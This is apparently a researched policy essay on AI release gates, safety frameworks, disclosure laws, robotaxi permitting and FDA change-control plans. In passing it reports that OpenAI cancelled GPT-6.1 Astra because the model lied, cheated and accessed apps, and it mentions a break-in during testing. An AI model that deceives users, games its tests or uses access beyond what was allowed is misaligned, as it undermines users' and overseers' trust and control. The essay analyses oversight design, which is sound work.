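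OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause are not entirely consistent. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that the framework had committed it to pausing once a model became Critical. But *Path to Astra* says the pause came after the break-in and was meant to strengthen the company's training systems. A September report in Fortune (2026) also attributes the pause to the break-in, and attributes only the further security restrictions to Astra's capabilities. The break-in explanation fits better, because OpenAI paused models that it had not designated as Critical.

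Public attention is harder to separate from the incidents themselves. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that members of Congress were pressing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) links the company's more cautious tone in September to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about its agents. At that time, chief executive Sam Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival developers.

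OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during this period despite the public attention. Caution was not obviously good publicity, either. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic after GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. An incident also gives engineers a fault to investigate, which is a reason to pause even without press coverage.

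The cancellation is the best evidence for case-by-case judgement. Criteria that covered only the published capability thresholds and the safeguards against misuse could have let GPT-6.1 Astra through, yet OpenAI cancelled the launch just before its annual developer conference. The temptation to release the model was smaller than it might have been, however. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. The cancelled model was an improvement to a new product, and OpenAI's most advanced training was already on hold. A company whose only competitive model had failed the same tests would have found it much harder to cancel the launch.

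Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because the next company to face such a decision may have more to lose by stopping.

### Earlier reviews and a shared limit

The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a gate before public release would have come too late to prevent it. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This would require evidence without setting a safety threshold. The paper treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

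In November, OpenAI set out two reviews, one before staff begin using a research model and one before the model is released. The company concentrates on containing models during research, on testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour during staff use, and on preventing misuse and misalignment at scale after release, so each review can cover the dangers of the next stage. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

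OpenAI also wants other developers to accept limits. In September, it called for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Two months later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

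> perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of ½ and ⅛ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. To compare their models, developers would need to test them on the same text, which no model had seen in training, and count words the same way.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for such a measure and thanks the company for publishing the figures despite that disadvantage.

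The proposed measure, perplexity, applies to the base model. GPT-6.1 Astra and any later model built from the same base would therefore have the same perplexity, even if only one of them deceived its users. Perplexity could help determine when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but developers would need other tests to check whether the safeguards work. Later training could also make a model more capable without changing the base model's perplexity.

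On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea into a proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

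Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that did not comply, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The two executives want shared rules so that careful developers do not fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage only if each laboratory believed that the others would stop too. This would be hard to believe if every laboratory measured its own models and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough.

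## Publishing criteria or keeping them internal

A laboratory could make its promises easier to believe by publishing its criteria and its results on each one. Publishing criteria is a separate choice from fixing them, since a laboratory can set an exact limit and keep it secret.

Outsiders cannot catch a company breaking a criterion they have never seen. Suppose the hypothetical freeway operator, whose limit is two injury crashes, would earn $5 million by opening freeways after a third crash, but would lose $20 million from lost permits and passengers if the breach were exposed. It has a financial reason to obey its limit only if the chance of exposure is above one in four. If the limit is secret, that chance is close to zero unless an employee talks. Publishing the limit raises the chance of exposure, provided the operator also publishes the crash count and somebody compares the two.

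Publication also lets outsiders see when a company loosens a criterion. Google DeepMind's framework once described a threshold for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration from the pace of 2020 to 2024, such as a doubling. The next version refers only to "historical rates". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the change by comparing the two published texts. It is less clear that such a change harms the company. Anthropic's much more conspicuous revision in 2026 made some people angry but did the company little visible commercial harm.

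The evidence that others copy what companies publish is better. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry practice, and makes it a duty. Much of its wording matches California's earlier law. But rivals can copy weak criteria as easily as strong ones. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors already offer, so if one company lowers its standards, the others may have grounds to lower theirs.

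### What happened when someone checked

Medical researchers have made public commitments of this kind for much longer than AI companies have, by publicly registering a trial's outcomes before it begins. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this works when someone checks the record. The study took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the investigators disclosed the change in the paper.

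The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, that the investigators had not declared as new. Fifty-eight trials had at least one discrepancy, but only 13 had left out a primary outcome altogether, so the total overstates the problem for the main results. The average trial had twelve secondary outcomes, and losing one may not matter much.

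Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that require papers to report the outcomes chosen in advance and explain any changes.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, as online comments |
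| *JAMA* | 11 | None |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | None |

The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. Another reply, quoted in *COMPare*, said that choosing outcomes in advance is important but "is not an altar at which to worship". Editors also argued, correctly, that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong, but the guidelines already allow investigators to change an outcome as long as they disclose the change.

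Registration thus made it possible to find the discrepancies, though this took between one and seven hours of work per trial. Most of the journals' readers still never saw a correction, because the editors who could have printed one had also approved the paper. Registration may still restrain investigators. Kaplan and Irvin found that far fewer large heart trials reported success on their main outcome after registration began. For a company's expansion gate, publication similarly needs a reader with time to check and some way of making the company respond, and a regulator that can suspend a permit has much more influence than a reader who can only write to the editor.

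### Twelve frameworks and what they commit companies to

A registered outcome is usually specific enough for an outsider to check, whereas a company's safety framework may not be. Stelling and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and scored a promise that the company "will" do something higher than a statement that it "may".

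Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere had the lowest, 8 per cent, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The companies have therefore copied one another's strongest commitments less readily than the idea of having a framework.

The frameworks are fairly clear about who decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for their go and no-go procedures, but none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. Readers don't learn what would make the decision-makers refuse. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

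The scores should be read with some caution. They measure only what a company has written down, so one with strict internal practices and a short public document scores badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, who call it aspirational. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other raters get different results. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while SaferAI scored the two almost equally. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

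The finding about vagueness is more reliable than the scores because anyone can look up phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the frameworks, but it is still the researchers' interpretation. Researchers could test it directly by asking people to predict a company's decisions from its framework and counting how often they were right.

### Reasons to keep criteria internal

A company that expects critics to hold it to its criteria may publish only those it is sure to meet. A car four times as safe as human drivers would exceed the freeway operator's limit of two crashes about 8 per cent of the time. To avoid failing in public, the operator might publish a limit of four, which such a car would exceed only 0.4 per cent of the time. But a car no safer than a human driver would then pass 63 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent under the limit of two. The operator could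 keep the stricter limit for internal use, but outsiders would then learn very little from the published one about how it decides.

Something like this may have happened at xAI, which develops the Grok models. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. The final framework of August 2025 left out the capability thresholds, replaced "would" with "may" in many places, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether it was avoiding an embarrassing result or had decided the thresholds were badly chosen. This is only one company, but the order of events fits the objection closely.

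The security objection depends on what the company publishes. A list of dangerous requests that a model's safeguards fail to block would help an attacker a great deal, but the percentage of such requests that the company is willing to let through would help much less. Companies therefore have a good reason to withhold test questions and details of safeguards, and a weaker reason to withhold the threshold. Nobody seems to have documented an attack that depended on knowing a company's threshold.

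Publishing test questions carries a greater risk of gaming than publishing targets, which the company's engineers already know. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Examiners avoid a similar problem by announcing the pass mark but keeping the questions secret until the exam.

### Partial disclosure and outside checks

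Waymo publishes its method but withholds most of its targets. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) praised the company's transparency and contrasted it with Tesla's efforts to keep basic data from the public. If a company can win praise for transparency without publishing its targets, it has less reason to publish them.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case since 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. This rests on five claims, that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, and Aurora divides each into narrower claims. Outsiders can look for gaps in this structure, for instance by checking whether any claim covers road works. But the public framework leaves out the evidence, so they can't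 judge whether a claim is true.

A company can also keep its criteria internal and let an outsider check them. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme and its remote assistance for cars in unusual situations. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies on writing claims and finding evidence for them, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. According to Waymo, the programme followed all the guidance in an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases.

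This is useful evidence that Waymo's staff do what its documents describe. But Waymo does not claim that the auditors judged whether its targets were strict enough, or whether any particular release had met them. Waymo made the announcement in the same month that it was correcting software that had let its cars drive past stopped school buses. A company can follow a sound procedure and still approve a bad release, so an audit of the procedure can't replace an audit of its release decisions.

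An auditor could check decisions without revealing the targets. Waymo could give its targets to TÜV SÜD before each evaluation, and TÜV SÜD could then publish how many targets the release missed and how many of those misses the Safety Board accepted. Outsiders would then know whether the company had changed its targets in the week of the launch, though not whether the targets were strict.

AI developers have gone further by letting assessors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce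 and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These rights are new. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, every company scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An assessor with private figures can also check what a company publishes. METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the speed-up in Anthropic's research.

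Redaction is the main weakness of these outside assessments. METR could tell readers of its broader study how much evidence Anthropic had removed, which helped, but readers still had to take the study's conclusions largely on trust. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because METR is there by agreement and a bank cannot send its examiners away.

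### Laws that require publication

Two American states and the European Union now have rules on what developers of the most powerful AI models must disclose, but none of these rules covers a robotaxi company's criteria for starting service on a freeway.

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses its assessments to decide whether to deploy. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

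New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's law, but it also requires the description to be "in detail". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires a company to state and justify its criteria for accepting risk. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The EU's AI Office sees the company's whole safety framework, while the public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's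 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Enforcement of the Act's rules for these models was due to begin in August 2026.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework? | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full; the public sometimes gets a summary |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
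| What must it do after an amendment? | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | The same | Record how and why it changed the framework, and give the AI Office access within five business days |
| Maximum fine for breaking its own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The code sets none of its own |

Only California's attorney general can sue for the state's penalty (California, 2025). The fines are small for the companies concerned. New York counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than eighteen hours. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter such a company more than the fine.

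Neither state tells a company how strict its thresholds must be. A developer could publish a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years and still comply with the law. The duty to comply with a published framework also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The law firm Davis Polk describes California's requirement as "an additional source of compliance risk". A company that writes "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause if the model passes this test" can hardly break its framework.

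Fear of liability is therefore a plausible motive for saying less, but there is little evidence yet that the laws have had this effect. xAI weakened its wording months before California's law came into force, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found vague also predate it. They answer the objection about liability by arguing that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. That is fair, but it will not persuade a company to write a precise commitment when a vague one satisfies the law.

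The rules on amendments also give developers some leeway. In California, a developer could raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that the old threshold would have stopped, and publish its justification for the change at the end of the month. The summary it must provide on the day of release might reveal the change, depending on how detailed it is. The developer might also decide that the change was too minor to report, since, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, the law does not define "material modification".

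Unlike the American laws, the European code requires each company that has signed it to assess, at least once a year, whether it has followed its own framework, and to record each time it did not and why. For an expansion gate, that record would amount to a list of waivers with reasons. The code also calls for public summaries, but they need not include this list.

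## When a regulator holds the gate

A developer that has to publish its framework may still decide for itself whether its product has passed. Giving that decision to a regulator is the usual remedy for a company that always wants to expand, because the regulator doesn't profit from the launch. But officials have interests of their own, and somebody still has to judge what is safe enough.

Suppose wrongly approving an expansion is r times as bad as wrongly refusing one. The decision-maker should then refuse whenever the chance that the system is unsafe exceeds 1/(1 + r). If r is 4 for society as a whole, the cut-off is 20 per cent. A company that bears a tenth of the harm from a wrong approval, but all the harm from a wrong refusal, has an r of 0.4 and would go ahead unless the chance exceeded 71 per cent. An official who gets 80 per cent of the blame for a wrong approval, but 10 per cent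 for a wrong refusal, has an r of 32 and would refuse above 3 per cent.

These figures are invented, but the official's caution is plausible, because people harmed by a bad approval are much easier to identify than people harmed by a bad refusal. Officials can also be too lenient if the politicians they answer to want an industry to grow. In either case, a regulator may need fixed criteria as much as a company does.

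### California's two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs the DMV's permission to drive and the CPUC's permission to charge fares, as Cruise did in 2023.

Under rules from April 2026, California's DMV requires light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one. Heavy trucks need a million miles in total, 200,000 of them in California (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

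If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, a robotaxi ten times as dangerous has a 37 per cent chance of completing its required 100,000 miles without one. A truck ten times as dangerous would average ten injury crashes in its required million miles, so the longer requirement could at least reveal a truck that dangerous.

Most of the decision therefore rests on the manufacturer's safety case, which the DMV reviews, possibly with outside experts. The department must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", which Covington points out the regulations do not define. It can revoke a permit on the same ground. This design combines a fixed minimum of evidence with a case-by-case approval decision made by someone outside the company.

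The CPUC's process is closer to a checklist. An operator needs the DMV's permit, insurance, and a passenger safety plan that covers, for example, how riders find the right car and how staff respond to hostile people. The commissioners vote on an operator's first driverless permit. If a later change to the service materially affects the plan, the operator sends the commission's staff an advice letter, which is a formal request for approval. Staff can approve the change themselves if they "need only determine as a technical matter" that it falls within what the commission has already authorised.

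Waymo has sent four such letters about its driverless service:

| Waymo's request | Filed | Approved | Days | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fared service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 | City agencies protested jointly |
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | Five |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | None |
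| Much more of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | Two |

The commissioners approved the first letter on the day they voted on Cruise. Staff approved the other three.

### The letter of January 2026

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan covering new territory, including Sacramento and San Diego, and the Ojai, the company's new electric vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already approved the vehicle and, on 21 November 2025, the territory.

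Disability groups, chambers of commerce and others sent twenty-nine letters of support. San Diego's public transport agency and its taxicab advisory committee protested. The agency feared that stalled robotaxis would block its buses and trolleys, citing San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that cities should have a say in whether the cars come.

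The commission's rules allow a protest on six grounds, such as a material error in the application or a conflict with the law, but exclude objections to a policy the commission has already settled. Waymo (2026) replied that neither protest disputed the adequacy of its safety plan, and that the commission had considered local control years earlier and rejected it as a "patchwork of local regulations".

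Staff suspended the letter for further review. On 1 May they asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later, and nobody protested the answer.

In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff approved the expansion because they found that Waymo's updated plan was complete under the commission's requirements and that its extra information answered their questions. They rejected both protests as attempts to reopen settled policy. They wrote that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely, and that wider policy belonged in a separate rulemaking already under way. The approval covers 18 counties, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026).

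None of these grounds concerns how well the cars drive. Between the DMV's approval in November and the CPUC's in August, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times and the company recalled its fleet's software. The DMV had already decided, and the CPUC's staff considered driving safety outside their authority, so nobody had to weigh the new evidence before the expansion took effect. The DMV could still have stepped in at any time, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways that November, but then it was responding to incidents rather than deciding on an expansion.

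San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had made a similar objection when it asked for a rehearing of Waymo's 2023 permit. It argued that the informal advice-letter process had produced too little evidence. The permit set no limit on area, hours or fleet size, and did not require Waymo to report how often its cars obstructed streets.

But the checklist has advantages. Waymo could see in advance what it had to submit, and San Diego's taxi operators could not block a competitor. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*, on Waymo's 2024 expansion, describes the approval as ministerial, meaning that staff check compliance without weighing the merits. Yet the fourth letter took more than three times as long as either of the two before it. It covered much more territory and a new vehicle, so the delay may have been justified, but it shows that officials who may not refuse a complete application still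 have some discretion over when to approve it. San Diego's complaint about stalled cars was not a valid protest either, but staff later asked Waymo about much the same subject.

Waymo also keeps a great deal of discretion after both agencies have approved, because its own Safety Board still decides most of the steps within the state's limits. Waymo may serve a very large area, on all road types, at all speed limits and times of day, and in all weather except widespread snow or ice. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) shows that the domain the DMV had approved already included freeways in March 2025, eight months before the company let public riders use them. Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 approval, the company again planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego while it continued testing in Sacramento.

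### Medical devices that may change after approval

A company that releases software every two weeks could not wait 198 days for each version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use AI, because a manufacturer must normally file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

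FDA guidance from 2024 divides a change plan into three parts. The maker first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, retraining, tests, acceptance criteria and how the update will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. With invented numbers, its plan might read:

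> The company may retrain the software on new patient records as long as its inputs and purpose stay the same. The company will test each new version on 2,000 patients whose records were not used in training. It will release the version only if the software detects at least 90 per cent of unstable episodes overall and 85 per cent in every age group, with fewer false alarms than the current version. Otherwise hospitals keep the current version.

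Suppose a retrained version cuts false alarms by a third and detects 93 per cent of episodes overall, but only 82 per cent among patients over 80. The company may not release it under the plan, even if its own doctors think the trade-off is worthwhile. It can submit this version to the FDA in the ordinary way and argue that the benefits outweigh the loss, or it can retrain the software and test it again. Each test on the same 2,000 patients is another chance to pass by luck, so a good plan also limits how often the company may reuse their data.

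Some changes fall outside the plan no matter how well the software performs. In the FDA's example, a version that predicts instability 15 minutes before it begins would need a new review, because the maker would be making a new claim. Selling the software for home use, or adding a sensor that the plan does not mention, would also need a new review. Lowering the 85 per cent floor would change the plan itself, which generally requires the FDA's agreement.

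This is the closest existing model of legally enforced pre-commitment. The device maker sets the criterion, the threshold and the consequence before it has the results, and it cannot loosen them on its own. If it ignores its plan, its device may be treated as illegal to sell. Anthropic, by contrast, can publish a weaker policy on the day that policy takes effect.

The law also prevents a series of small changes to one device from lowering the standard for the next company. Makers often get a device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, not one its maker has since altered.

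The FDA's reviewers still use judgement when they decide whether 85 per cent is high enough and whether 2,000 patients are enough. But they decide this once for a whole class of changes, before anyone has a new version to sell. The maker then runs the tests itself, and no outsider has to approve the result. If retraining introduced a fault that the tests did not cover, the plan would not stop it, and patients would depend on the maker's monitoring and on the FDA's power to act after the release.

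Such a plan would have the same limits for a robotaxi operator as any other written test. It would suit routine software releases much better than the launch of a first freeway service.

### Government access to frontier models

The US government began reviewing frontier models in 2026 without publicly defining what it was looking for. On 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Officials use classified benchmarking to decide which models the framework covers, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

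The order, by its own terms, does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls removed the models from public access altogether, although Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Conner (2026) recounts the models' return on 1 July in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare.

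OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days after the limited release, the administration reportedly cleared the model for a broad release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank often criticizes the president, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Both are probably right about the effect, because a developer that had just seen a rival lose its best models for 19 days would hesitate to refuse a request, whatever the order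 called it.

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what law the framework rested on.

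The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's November report, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages in a letter of 30 October, saying that no part could reasonably be separated and released. The records include the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

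### Secret tests and secret procedures

The government claimed three exemptions for the seven-page framework, covering classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. There is a reasonable argument for the first. A benchmark for dangerous hacking may reveal which systems the government fears a model could break into, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. A fixed public trigger might also be easy to avoid. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes, for instance, that if the trigger were the amount of computing used in training, a developer could stay under it and then add capabilities cheaply in later training. The article concludes that any trigger, published or classified, should be open to revision and serve only as a first screen before tests of dangerous capabilities.

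These are good reasons to keep test questions secret, and perhaps thresholds. They do not justify secrecy about who makes the decision, how long it may take or what a developer can do after a refusal. Publishing the framework's legal basis would not help a hacker. American courts have also generally held that the rules an agency actually applies are not privileged deliberation, so classification is probably a stronger ground for secrecy than that privilege.

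The argument against secret criteria is that nobody outside can tell whether officials are applying them or are favouring or punishing a company. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a company while they clear a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's use of its models, so people could easily suspect that the action was a punishment, and that suspicion was hard to dispel. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and OpenAI's was restricted for 12. The difference may reflect the risks, but outsiders cannot check that without published criteria.

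Secrecy can also hide a lack of preparation. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had not hired the experts they needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". A classified threshold might be exact and strict, or officials might be deciding case by case. Developers cannot plan for either, so the framework gives them none of the guidance that makes a fixed criterion useful.

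### Challenging the decision

| | California's robotaxi permits | FDA change plans | US access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Test miles and the contents of the passenger safety plan | Permitted changes, tests and acceptance criteria | A review period of up to 30 days; perhaps a classified threshold |
| Left to judgement | Whether the risk is unreasonable | Whether to authorise the plan | Unknown |
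| Public | The rules, the CPUC's applications and protests, and its reasons | The law, the guidance and usually a summary of the plan | The executive order, but not the framework |
| How to challenge a refusal | A hearing at the DMV; review by the commissioners of a staff decision; then the courts | Appeal to senior FDA officials, then the courts | No published route |

Opponents of an approval have fewer options than a company that has been refused one. In California, they can protest and ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision, but the approval stays in force during the review, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The commission upheld its staff's 2024 approval after such a request, then denied San Mateo County a rehearing. The FDA has no comparable protest period for an ordinary medical device.

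Even so, San Diego's transport agency could read why it had lost, and it knew to pursue its complaint in the open rulemaking. A developer whose model the government holds back has no stated reason to dispute. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a formal permit requirement, because the order relies on no statute that would allow one. If the administration only asks a developer to hold a model back, a court has much less to block. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review.

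The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. This would let officials act on a danger no one had foreseen, which a fixed list of thresholds might not allow. But they would have to give reasons while the restriction was in force, and it would end unless they could justify renewing it.
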